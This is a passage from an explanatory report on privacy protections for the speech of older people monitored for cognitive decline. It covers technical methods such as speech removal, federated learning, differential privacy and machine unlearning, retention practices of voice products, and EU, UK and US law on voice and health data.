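| F1 for recognising home activities | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Speech removal hid almost as many words as muting did and preserved far more information about the activity. The 2.2% in the last column is due to chance, because Whisper sometimes produces words when nobody is speaking. Subtracting it leaves about 3% of the words, or 150 a day for someone who speaks 5,000. The F1 score barely changed for vacuum cleaning but fell from 0.81 to 0.59 for eating, which would matter to a family worried about missed meals.

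Speakers are probably easier to identify than an equal error rate (EER) of 43.8% suggests. Nicolaou and Efstratiou matched one clip at a time, but a monitor would produce thousands from the same home. In Dufour and colleagues' tests, combining recordings made speakers much easier to identify. Nicolaou and Efstratiou also did not test an attacker who trains software on the processed audio, or measure whether the remaining sound reveals age or illness.

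The evidence from real homes is thin. Volunteers recorded their routines with phones, and speech removal cut the estimated share of speech from 8.5% to 2.7% according to one detector, but only from 20.0% to 10.6% according to another. The activity classifier did no better than guessing on homes it had not been trained on, so we can't tell from these recordings how many useful sounds survived. Even so, the approach suits fall monitoring well, because a company that never stores Ruth's conversations cannot search them for signs of dementia five years later.

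### Processing on the device

Some tasks need speech, but a device can process it without sending it to a company. Amazon offered this option on some Echo devices. It ended the option on 28 March 2025 as it added generative AI to Alexa, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

Apple's Siri processes some requests on the device, and each device's settings show whether it does. Otherwise Apple's servers process the audio but don't store it unless the user opts in, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, runs partly on the device and partly on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple says those servers don't keep requests or make them accessible to the company.

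Processing speech on the device protects Ruth's privacy from the company more than from her family. Siri keeps a history on the device, and someone who can unlock the device may be able to read that history. A device could also calculate a decline score locally and send only the score, but that is the information Ruth would least like to share.

### Keeping features and separating names

A clinic that wants to track the pauses in Ruth's speech could calculate one number a month and delete the audio. After 18 months it would hold 18 numbers instead of about 3,700 recordings. Nobody could hear her talking to her sister, but the numbers would still be health data about her.

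More detailed features reveal much more. Nicolaou and Efstratiou cite Kirigami, an earlier project in which speech recognisers given extra training recovered more than half the words from features that audio systems commonly store. Speaker embeddings and transcripts are personal data too, since either can identify Ruth. Discarding the audio would also make it harder for her to challenge a wrong score.

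Storing names separately from recordings gives some protection if a thief takes only one of the two. A clinic can label each patient's recordings with a random code and keep the list that links codes to patients in another system, under different staff. However, a patient's recordings still share a code, so anyone who recognises the patient in one can find the rest.

Apple goes further with Siri transcripts, filing them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not tied to the user's account. This makes it hard to connect requests a person made months apart, so the transcripts do not readily form a speech profile. However, it also means Apple could not easily find one person's transcripts if she asked for them. If a user also lets Apple keep audio, her voice could in principle be used to link the recordings.

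### Research without copying the recordings

Researchers who need to study many people's speech don't each need a copy of the recordings. In a trusted research environment, such as the AD Workbench for Alzheimer's research, they analyse data without taking it off the platform, as Saunders and colleagues explain. The operator can limit who has access and check what researchers export. However, approved researchers may still hear the recordings, and a model they train there and export may retain information about the speakers.

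Federated learning trains a shared model while the recordings stay where they are. A central server sends the model to each hospital or device, which adjusts it using its own recordings and returns only the adjustments. The server combines these into a new model and repeats the process. The adjustments can still reveal information about the speakers. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, compared models before and after training on a single sentence. Without any audio, they distinguished men aged 18 to 24 from men aged 35 to 44 with 94% to 100% accuracy. For dysarthria, which they tested with only 15 speakers, accuracy ranged from 59% to 81% across three models.

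One sentence from one speaker is close to the worst case for privacy. Averaging many people's adjustments would hide each person better, but a small memory clinic has few people to average. Traits that were rare in a model's original training data seemed to leak most, and the speech of people with dementia is probably rare there too. When Al-Ali and colleagues trained a model beforehand on 137 samples covering ten accents, their ability to identify those accents collapsed. Training beforehand on the speech of older and cognitively impaired people might help in the same way.

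Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell from a result whether one particular record contributed to it. Formally, a method *A* satisfies it if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of results *S*:

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. In training, software limits how far each record can change the model and then adds noise. Small groups need more noise relative to the result. If researchers publish the average share of silence in 10,000 people's speech, one person can move that average by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a little noise hides her. One of the 15 Alexa users in *Cog-TiPRO* could move their group's average by almost 7 points. At ε = 1, the standard method would typically add noise of about that size, which is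 nearly as large as the sharp 8-point rise in Ruth's pauses in the earlier example.

With a large group, differential privacy can seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, used recordings of 2,839 German speakers. Accuracy at telling three speech conditions and healthy speech apart fell from 99.1% to 95.3% at ε = 7.51. But nearly all the healthy speakers were under 30 and nearly all those with dysarthria were over 30, so the model could separate these groups partly by age. Finding early decline among people in their seventies is much harder, and noise might reduce accuracy more there. The privacy guarantee is also loose, since e^7.51 is about 1,800. At ε = 0.9, accuracy fell to 88.3%, according to a table in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*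 (2025).

The noise did stop one practical attack. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues partly reconstructed a man's speech from the updates of an ordinary model, but got nothing recognisable from the private one. They also report that, with only 100 participants, a private model for Parkinson's disease worked about as well as an ordinary one after first being trained on a large public collection of healthy speech. Small clinics may therefore be able to use differential privacy if they start with a model already trained on public speech.

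Strong privacy protection can make a model useless even when its accuracy looks good. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,000 clips to sort speakers into three gender categories. At ε = 0.12, the model gave every clip the same label. A decline detector that failed this way could label everyone healthy and still be 90% accurate in a group where 10% had MCI.

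Their guarantee also covers only a single recording. Under the standard rule, ε grows in proportion to the number of recordings, so a value of 0.5 for one command becomes 23.5 for the 47 that Ruth gives in a week. Anyone using the method on speech profiles should calculate the guarantee for each person.

### How long products keep speech

The makers' own pages describe very different retention periods.

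| Product | What the maker keeps | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa | Recordings and transcripts until the customer deletes them | Delete after 3 or 18 months, or save no recordings and keep transcripts for 30 days |
| Google Gemini for Home | Voice requests for 18 months, if Home History and Voice Match are on | Delete after 3 or 36 months, never delete, or turn history off |
| Apple Siri | Transcripts for up to two years, and a reviewed sample for longer | Allow Apple to keep audio too, or delete the history on the device |
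| ElliQ | Personal information during use and for at least six years afterwards | Withdraw consent through customer support |

Default settings matter most when the user has no login. A store like Ruth's would stop growing after 18 months under Google's default but keep growing under Amazon's. While the history is on, Google also uses it to train generative AI models, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

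ElliQ's six-year retention period is hard to justify for a companion robot. Its maker doesn't design it for people with severe cognitive impairment, so some owners will presumably stop using it because their dementia has worsened. The six years begin then, and deleting the information sooner depends on someone contacting customer support. Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), outside companies store personal information in the cloud and some may have access to it, although the ElliQ website assures customers that only the robot has access to what it collects.

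### What deletion leaves behind

Ruth may be unable to delete anything herself. On the older Alexa, once the account holder had enabled the feature, she could say "delete everything I said today". Alexa+ does not accept such requests, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so switching to it would remove a way for her to delete recordings without her daughter's login.

If Ruth's daughter deletes the history, Amazon may still keep transcripts attached to feedback and records of what Alexa did and which products Ruth searched for. Developers of third-party apps may keep their own data, and copies without her name may also remain. This happens because derived data is usually stored in a separate file, so a program that erases a recording won't erase the mood label calculated from it unless someone has linked the two. Companies should keep a record of every transcript,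 embedding, score and shared copy that came from each recording, so that a single request can delete them all.

Models are harder to correct because each recording slightly changes many of the same numbers during training, so no part of the model comes only from Ruth's recordings. Amazon tells customers that it may keep using systems trained on their data after deleting the data.

The most reliable way to remove the influence of someone's recordings from a model is to retrain it without them, but *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. "Machine unlearning" tries to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a speech recogniser trained on recordings of 100 people, five of whom it was supposed to forget.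 An attack meant to detect whether someone's voice was in the training data scored 60.1% on the five before unlearning and 52.6% afterwards, compared with 52.7% on a model retrained without them.

The initial trace was fairly weak, and five people reading in a studio are too few to show that the method works for a commercial assistant. Two rival methods had the side effect of making the recogniser get almost every word wrong when the five spoke. If a company used either of those methods to withdraw Ruth's recordings from training, her smart speaker would no longer understand her.

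Unlearning can also conflict with minimisation. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* that most methods need the rest of the training data, which the company may already have deleted. Their alternative needs only the recordings the model should forget, so the company would have to use it before deleting those recordings. It is much simpler to leave Ruth's speech out of training unless she has separately agreed to its use.

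### The long history that detection needs

Detecting decline depends on comparing recent speech with older, healthier speech, which data minimisation would normally discard. Suppose the eight-point rise in Ruth's pauses, four standard deviations in the earlier example, happened gradually over two years. Software that kept only three months of data would record a rise of at most half a standard deviation, which looks like ordinary variation.

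Data minimisation allows an organisation to keep a long history if its stated purpose needs one. If Ruth has asked a clinic to watch for decline, the clinic can justify keeping several years of measurements. The possibility of a better detector in the future is not enough reason for a retailer that sells her a kitchen timer to keep them.

Monthly figures preserve the trend, but researchers can't apply a new method to deleted audio or check whether a sudden change came from a new microphone. As a compromise, the clinic could keep short recordings that Ruth makes knowingly, perhaps three minutes every three months. After 18 months, it would have 18 minutes of audio instead of about three hours of everyday commands. The clinic would have a long record of her speech without keeping recordings of her daily life, though it might miss a change that appears only when she isn't being tested.

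### Three designs for Ruth

The table is an illustration. The periods are proposals, not legal limits or the settings of real products.

| Design | Data needed | Retention period | Deletion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer-only assistant | The current command, processed on the device, and the time the alarm should ring | Audio for a few seconds; the alarm time until it rings | The device has understood the command; the alarm has rung or Ruth has cancelled it |
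| Personalised companion | Recent conversation as text, and a short list of facts Ruth has approved, such as her sister's name | Text for 30 days; facts for a year unless Ruth renews them | Ruth asks it to forget something, stops using it or dies, or a period runs out |
| Clinical monitor | A three-minute recording every three months, and the measurements from it | Audio for a year so that staff can check odd results; measurements for three years, renewable | Ruth withdraws consent, nobody with authority renews it, or the monitoring ends |

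The companion's data is the hardest to limit, because remembering what Ruth says is part of what makes it good company. It could store her sister's name, Joan, without keeping the conversation in which Ruth mentioned it. Even a short list of such facts could help a fraudster, so Ruth should be able to hear the list read aloud and delete anything on it.

The clinical monitor keeps data longest, but it records far less than a smart speaker. Its deletion rules also have to cover the measurements and any copies sent to researchers. If a doctor has put a result in Ruth's medical record, the rules for medical records apply to that copy.

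If one device did all three jobs, its maker might be tempted to keep everything for as long as the clinic needs its measurements. Storing the data for each job separately would prevent this. The egg timer could then delete Ruth's request within seconds, even if the clinic tracked her speech for years.

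## European Union and United Kingdom rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each organisation to justify what personal data it collects and how long it keeps it. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. No European or British law sets a specific time limit on how long a company may keep Ruth's recordings. Under both regulations, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller" and carries most of the duties. Amazon is the controller of the recordings from Ruth's speaker, and the memory clinic would be the controller of whatever it copied or computed from them.

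### Personal data, biometric data and health data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ruth's recordings qualify even though they are stored in her daughter's account, because her family could easily tell Amazon whose voice is on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads "any information" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A decline score is also an assessment of a person, so it is Ruth's personal data even when it is wrong.

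Speech data may still be personal data after the speaker's name is removed. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A researcher who receives only coded monthly pause lengths might be in that position. This would be much harder to claim for a researcher who receives the audio, since voice-matching software and a birthday video might be enough to identify the speaker.

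Data protection largely ends when Ruth dies. The UK GDPR covers only living people, and the EU leaves rules on dead people's data to its member states. Ruth's daughter and any visitors on the recordings would keep their own rights.

Biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify them. A recording of someone talking in their kitchen is therefore not biometric data, but a voiceprint computed from it is. When the voiceprint's purpose is to identify someone, as with Alexa's voice ID, it becomes special category data, which organisations may not use without a specific exception. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants*, the EU's data protection authorities proposed that users would have to consent freely, which means offering them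 an equivalent service without a voiceprint, and that the voiceprint should stay on the user's device.

Health data is special category data whatever the purpose. Three judgments of the Court of Justice make it very difficult to argue that an inferred decline score falls outside the definition:

- In *OT* (2022), Lithuanian law required officials to declare interests online, including their partner's name. The Court held that publishing the name was special category processing because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.
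- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A probable link to the customer's health is enough.

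A false score for cognitive decline is still health data, so a company whose software detects decline from speech cannot avoid the rules on health data by showing that most of the people the software flags are not in decline.

It is less clear whether a recording is health data before anyone analyses it. The Court is unlikely to have intended the mere possibility of an inference to be enough, because every voicemail in Europe would then be special category data. On a narrower reading, "What's the weather?" becomes health data when someone runs a detector on it, while "remind me to take my dementia tablets" is health data from the start. But the Court also held in *Meta* that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. It could therefore cover years of an older person's requests, which will almost certainly include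 a reminder about pills.

British courts may take these three judgments into account but need not follow them, because they postdate the UK's departure from the EU. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, considers how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. A company that builds a tool to detect cognitive decline is plainly drawing that inference deliberately, so the result should be the same as under the three judgments.

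### Legal bases and special-category conditions

Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and explicit consent is one of several exceptions to the prohibition on processing special category data in Article 9. Saunders and colleagues therefore overstate the GDPR's requirements when they describe it as requiring clear consent for collecting speech data. The table gives the most plausible combination of legal basis and exception for each use of Ruth's speech in the UK.

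| Use | Legal basis | Special-category condition |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an egg timer | Legitimate interests | None needed |
| Recognising Ruth by her voice | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Monthly analysis by an NHS memory clinic | Public task | Health care, under a duty of confidentiality |
| University research | Public task | Scientific research, with safeguards |
| Targeting adverts with a decline score | Consent | Explicit consent |

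A company would normally rely on its contract with the customer as the legal basis for using voice data to set a timer. That basis requires a contract with the person whose data the company uses, but Amazon's contract is with Ruth's daughter. Nor did her daughter consent on Ruth's behalf by ticking the box when she set up the speaker.

The clinic should ask Ruth before analysing her speech, because medical ethics and confidentiality require it, but under data protection law it can rely on its public task rather than her consent. That legal basis does not become doubtful when her capacity fades. However, withdrawing her agreement does not automatically make further use unlawful under the GDPR. She would have to object, and the clinic could refuse if it had compelling grounds.

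Another exception allows organisations to use health data to protect the vital interests of someone who cannot consent. An ambulance service could rely on it after a fall, but it is meant for emergencies and would not justify listening to someone for years in case one happens.

A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies to information on a user's own device. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) how the two laws interact. Under the directive, a provider doesn't need prior consent to carry out a request, but does need it to store or read information on the device for any other purpose, such as advertising or using Ruth's requests to improve the speech recogniser.

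### Purpose, retention and impact assessment

An organisation that collects data for one purpose may use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible, or if it has fresh consent or specific legal authority. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, what the person would expect and how the new use could affect them. All four factors would probably weigh against an engineer who ran a new cognitive decline detector on Ruth's old weather requests.

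Data protection rules are looser for scientific research, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened them further. Under the Act, research includes commercial work that "can reasonably be described as scientific", and people can consent to an area of research when the exact purpose is not yet known. A company could therefore argue that developing a detector from old recordings is research. It would still need a special-category condition. In most cases it also could not use the research exemptions to make decisions about particular people, so it might be able to train a detector on Ruth's speech under these rules but could not rely on them to give her a score.

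Some voice assistants keep personal data until users ask for its deletion, a practice the EDPB considers incompatible with the GDPR's limit on storage. Amazon still does this by default with Alexa recordings, more than five years after the EDPB issued its guidelines. The guidelines do not bind courts, so Amazon can argue that its customers want a permanent history, but that argument is weak for Ruth, who has never seen the setting.

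Under the guidelines, providers should also minimise data by filtering out background noise and other people's voices where possible. If staff discover an accidental recording, the company must delete it unless it has a valid legal basis for keeping it. Providers should also consider whether each function needs a registered user. Setting an egg timer, for example, surely does not. When a device has no screen, the company must still give people the required information, and the Board recommends doing so by voice. At present, Ruth's daughter is probably the only person who sees the privacy notice.

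An organisation must assess the impact on people before it begins any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to their rights. The European Data Protection Board thinks voice assistants very likely need such an assessment. Detecting cognitive decline from speech adds two strong reasons for one, because it uses health data and the people profiled may be vulnerable. The assessment must explain why the processing is necessary, the risks to those people and how the organisation will address them. If the remaining risk is still high, the organisation must consult its regulator before starting. The organisation does not have to publish the assessment, so the people profiled may never know what it found.

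### Profiling and automated decisions

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or reliability. Computing a decline score is profiling, so the ordinary rules apply to it. Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing insurance.

A company that sells scores cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the decision to its customer. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a German agency selling credit scores to banks was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score, if the bank drew strongly on that score. The same would apply to a company that computed scores for cognitive decline if an insurer routinely rejected people with high scores. It would not apply to a clinic that uses a flag to decide whom a nurse should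 visit and lets the nurse form her own judgment.

In the EU, software may make such a decision from health data only with the person's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The UK's 2025 Act relaxed the general rule, so companies can now automate many significant decisions if they offer an explanation and a human review. But it kept tight restrictions on decisions that rely on special category data, such as health data. The reform would therefore do little for a British insurer that wanted to use Ruth's decline score.

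### Access, correction and erasure

Ruth can ask any controller for a copy of her data, including scores, labels and voiceprints, and for the names of those who received it. The controller normally has a month to reply. Amazon could reasonably doubt who she is, because the account belongs to someone else. She could offer a voice sample, but Amazon would then have to compute a new voiceprint to decide whether she may see the old recordings. A letter from her daughter would be simpler, if her daughter is willing to write one.

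A person whose speech is scored wrongly has a right to have the score corrected. The company might reply that the record is accurate because the software did produce that score. The person can at least require the company to add further information to the record, such as a normal result from a memory clinic, and to restrict use of the score while it checks whether the score is accurate.

She can also have her data erased when she withdraws consent, when it is no longer needed, or when the controller used it unlawfully. Exceptions cover legal claims, some health records, and research that deletion would seriously impair. Erasure extends to derived data, but it is harder to determine whether it covers models trained on the data. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

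The EDPB says users should be able to exercise these rights with easy voice commands. Alexa+ does not meet this standard because it no longer accepts spoken requests to delete recordings.

### When the household exemption covers Ruth's daughter

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". If Ruth's daughter listens to the history at home because she is worried about her mother, this exemption most likely covers her, even if Ruth would be furious. Amazon, which provides the means of processing the recordings, is still bound by the GDPR.

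Two cases show the limits of the household exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put up a web page about her colleagues that mentioned one woman's injured foot. The Court held that the page contained health data and that publishing it to anyone on the internet was not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose home had been attacked installed a camera that also filmed the street. The exemption did not cover him because the street was a public space.

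Ruth's daughter would therefore lose the exemption if she posted a funny recording of her mother on a public page. She would probably lose it if she ran the account as her mother's paid carer, or if the device also recorded the shared hallway of a block of flats. Sending one clip to Ruth's doctor is borderline, though the surgery would certainly be a controller of its copy. It is also doubtful that the exemption covers using the device to check on a paid care worker, because supervising someone at work is hardly a purely household matter. A home-care agency can never rely on the exemption.

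Other laws may apply where data protection law does not. In Germany, it is a crime to record someone's private speech without authority. In England, Ruth could sue her daughter for misuse of private information, but few mothers would take legal action against their children.

### Who can consent or claim rights for Ruth

The GDPR has rules for children's consent to online services but none for adults who have lost capacity. Their consent is left to national law, which varies from country to country.

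In England and Wales, an attorney appointed by Ruth or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection can consent for her within the limits of their authority. No statute expressly allows them to request her data, but the ICO considers it reasonable to assume that an attorney or deputy for property and affairs may do so. A health and welfare attorney would be the more natural person to decide about a decline score, but can act only once Ruth lacks the capacity to make that decision. If Ruth's daughter is neither her attorney nor her deputy, she cannot consent for Ruth by clicking on a consent form.

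In Germany, a court can appoint a *Betreuer*, a legal representative who acts only in the areas the court specifies and only where support is necessary. The appointment alone does not remove the adult's legal capacity. The court must expressly grant authority over the adult's telecommunications, so a representative appointed for financial matters could not use that authority to take over a smart speaker account and read the messages. People can avoid a court appointment by granting a power of attorney in advance.

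The two systems differ most when Ruth objects. An English attorney decides in her best interests, but under German rules in force since 2023, a *Betreuer* must generally follow her wishes. The main exception is when following them would seriously endanger her or her property and her illness prevents her from recognising this. If Ruth lived in Berlin and kept unplugging the speaker, her *Betreuer* would usually have to leave it unplugged.

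Authority granted in one country to act for a vulnerable adult may be difficult to use in another. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists the cross-border protection of vulnerable adults among the subjects of the October session.

Neither system fully settles what happens to consent that Ruth gave while she had capacity. The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, so a controller could argue that the consent she signed at 80 is still valid at 83. But the GDPR also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give, and that is not the case for someone who has forgotten that she consented. A controller that relies on consent should therefore ask her at the start who may withdraw it for her, and check that this person will have the legal authority to do so.

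### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and bans a short list of practices outright. One ban concerns systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. To establish a breach, a regulator must prove each of these elements:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service there or used it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability of a person or a specific group.
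3. The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
4. The objective or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
5. The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

The ban could apply to the shopping assistant that learned to repeat offers to forgetful customers, even if the company never intended to target people with dementia, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives. Dementia is a disability on any ordinary reading, and if MCI is not, the regulator could try to rely on age.

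The last element, significant harm, would probably be the hardest to prove. A single unwanted kettle would not qualify. The Act's preamble recognises that harms can accumulate over time, so repeated purchases that cost a pensioner several thousand euros would make a much stronger case. The regulator would also have to show that she made the purchases because of her failing memory and not because she wanted the products. To prove that for a group, it might need to know which customers have dementia, and the company's records may not include that information.

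Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The UK has no equivalent ban on AI systems, but its consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices and takes account of customers who are vulnerable because of age or ill health. A British regulator may find this law easier to use because it does not have to prove anything about how the software works.

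### Emotion recognition and sorting people by voice

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system is one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which under the Act need not be capable of identifying anyone. This covers software that judges a person's mood from their tone of voice, but apparently not software that uses only a transcript, so a check-in service could avoid these rules by transcribing speech and discarding the audio before assessing mood. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, and cognitive decline presumably does not either.

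The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A home care agency that used a microphone in Ruth's living room to detect whether her care worker sounded irritable would probably break the ban. But the agency could use the same microphone to assess Ruth's mood, and would only have to tell her that it was doing so.

Biometric categorisation means using biometric data to assign people to categories. The EU AI Act bans using it to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits health, age and disability, so the ban does not cover inferring dementia from a voice. A system that does this would probably count as "high-risk", because it sorts people by a sensitive characteristic. Emotion recognition is also high-risk where it is legal, as is AI that sets prices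 or assesses risk for life and health insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight.

These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just described. It also clarified that a company that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch voice-based decline detectors before then.

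Another change should help people whom detectors misjudge. Developers may now use special category data to find and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, where strictly necessary. For example, a company could use data on ethnic origin to check whether its detector mistakes certain accents for signs of dementia. It may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It may not share the data and must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

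### When a decline detector becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device under EU law if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring a disease in individual people. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose. An app that counts how many different words someone uses is therefore a device if it is sold to "detect early signs of dementia", but not if it is sold to people who enjoy word games.

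Many products will fall between the two. A home-care company that advertises alerts about "changes in communication" can argue that it offers general support, but that argument fails if its sales staff tell agencies that the alerts detect dementia early. A disclaimer that the product "is not a diagnostic tool" will not help much if the rest of the page suggests that it is.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions normally falls into class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess it before sale, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence that it works, far more than a study with 15 Alexa users would provide. Great Britain still applies older rules, under which similar software can fall into the lowest class, where manufacturers largely certify the software themselves. A hospital that builds a detector for its own patients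 can avoid parts of the EU procedure under certain conditions.

From 2 August 2028, a medical device that is an AI system and needs independent assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, though the Commission can limit duties that device law already covers equally well.

A retailer that secretly computes cognitive decline scores to choose adverts has no medical purpose, so it is not making a medical device and needs no clinical evidence. Device law is therefore stricter for companies that openly offer to detect dementia than for those that do so secretly, which have to be regulated under the GDPR instead.

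### The law in December 2026

The EU's "digital omnibus" consists of two packages of changes to digital law. The AI package is law, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package that would change the GDPR is still a proposal.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act bans on exploitation, workplace emotion recognition and some categorisation | In force since February 2025 |
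| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for voice-based categorisation and emotion recognition | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR changes in the digital omnibus | Under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Main data protection changes in force since February 2026 |

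The high-risk duties were delayed because standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

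The Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify a person. A company holding unnamed voice clips might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover them because it could not identify the speakers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition. They would still allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models and for biometric verification, with new safeguards.

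Those changes may still take some time. The member states can negotiate with Parliament only once it has settled its own position, and in its *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb counts more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the current GDPR applies to Ruth's recordings.

The UK Act made several smaller changes. Organisations that use data to safeguard an adult at risk no longer have to weigh their interests against that person's in each case, though they still need a special-category condition for health data. When someone asks for a copy of their data, a controller only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Since June 2026, controllers must have a complaints procedure and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

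Regulators have acted against companies and public bodies over voice data, though not over decline scores. In 2019 the ICO ordered the UK's tax authority to delete about five million voiceprints because it had enrolled callers in a voice ID system without proper consent. That year, Hamburg's regulator opened proceedings over contractors who listened to Google Assistant recordings, and Google suspended the practice. In 2022 the Hungarian regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using AI to analyse customers' emotions on recorded service calls. The bank had told callers that it recorded them but not that it analysed their emotions.

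The Hungarian case is the closest to one involving a hidden decline score, and it suggests that existing law can apply to such scores. But someone must first discover the score, and a person with dementia is poorly placed to do that or to complain. German consumer associations can sue over some data protection breaches without a particular victim's authority. The UK chose not to give privacy groups a similar power, so a British charity would need Ruth's authority to complain on her behalf, and by then she may be unable to give it.

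## United States and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The legal protection for a recording of someone's speech depends mainly on who holds it and which state the speaker lives in. Suppose Ruth lives in the United States and says, "I forgot my tablets again," with a long pause before "tablets". A hospital-room recorder, her smart speaker and a home-care agency's microphone could all capture that sentence, but different laws would apply to each recording.

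| Law | Hospital | Smart speaker | Home-care monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (federal health privacy law) | Applies | Does not apply | Applies if the agency provides health care and bills insurers electronically |
| Illinois biometric privacy act | Excludes patients' data | Applies to voiceprints | Applies to voiceprints, unless they count as health-care data |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Excludes data that HIPAA protects | Applies | Applies where HIPAA does not |
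| Federal Trade Commission Act | Applies to for-profit hospitals | Applies | Applies to for-profit companies |

### HIPAA and the hospital's copy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health insurers, companies that process medical bills, and providers that bill insurers electronically, including almost every hospital. It also binds contractors that handle patient data for these organisations. If a hospital records Ruth's sentence during her care, the recording and any decline score computed from it are protected health information. The hospital can use both to treat her without her permission, but it generally needs her signed authorisation to sell them or use them for marketing.

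Amazon is not acting as any of these organisations when it sells a speaker to Ruth's daughter, so HIPAA doesn't cover Amazon's recordings. If Ruth gave copies to a memory clinic, HIPAA would cover the clinic's copies but not Amazon's originals. If she told the hospital to send her recordings to a wellness app, HIPAA would normally not apply to the app's copy.

Whether HIPAA applies to a home-care monitor can depend on how the agency gets paid, so two people with the same device could have different rights. An agency that sends nurses and bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, has to follow HIPAA, and so does a monitoring company that handles patient data for it. An agency that sends companions to help with cooking and charges the family directly probably does not.

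HIPAA does not restrict data that a hospital has properly de-identified. Under one method, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints, and have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from the remaining data. The rule does not specify whether an ordinary recording counts as a voiceprint, but a careful hospital would assume that it might, since software can quickly compute a voiceprint from the audio.

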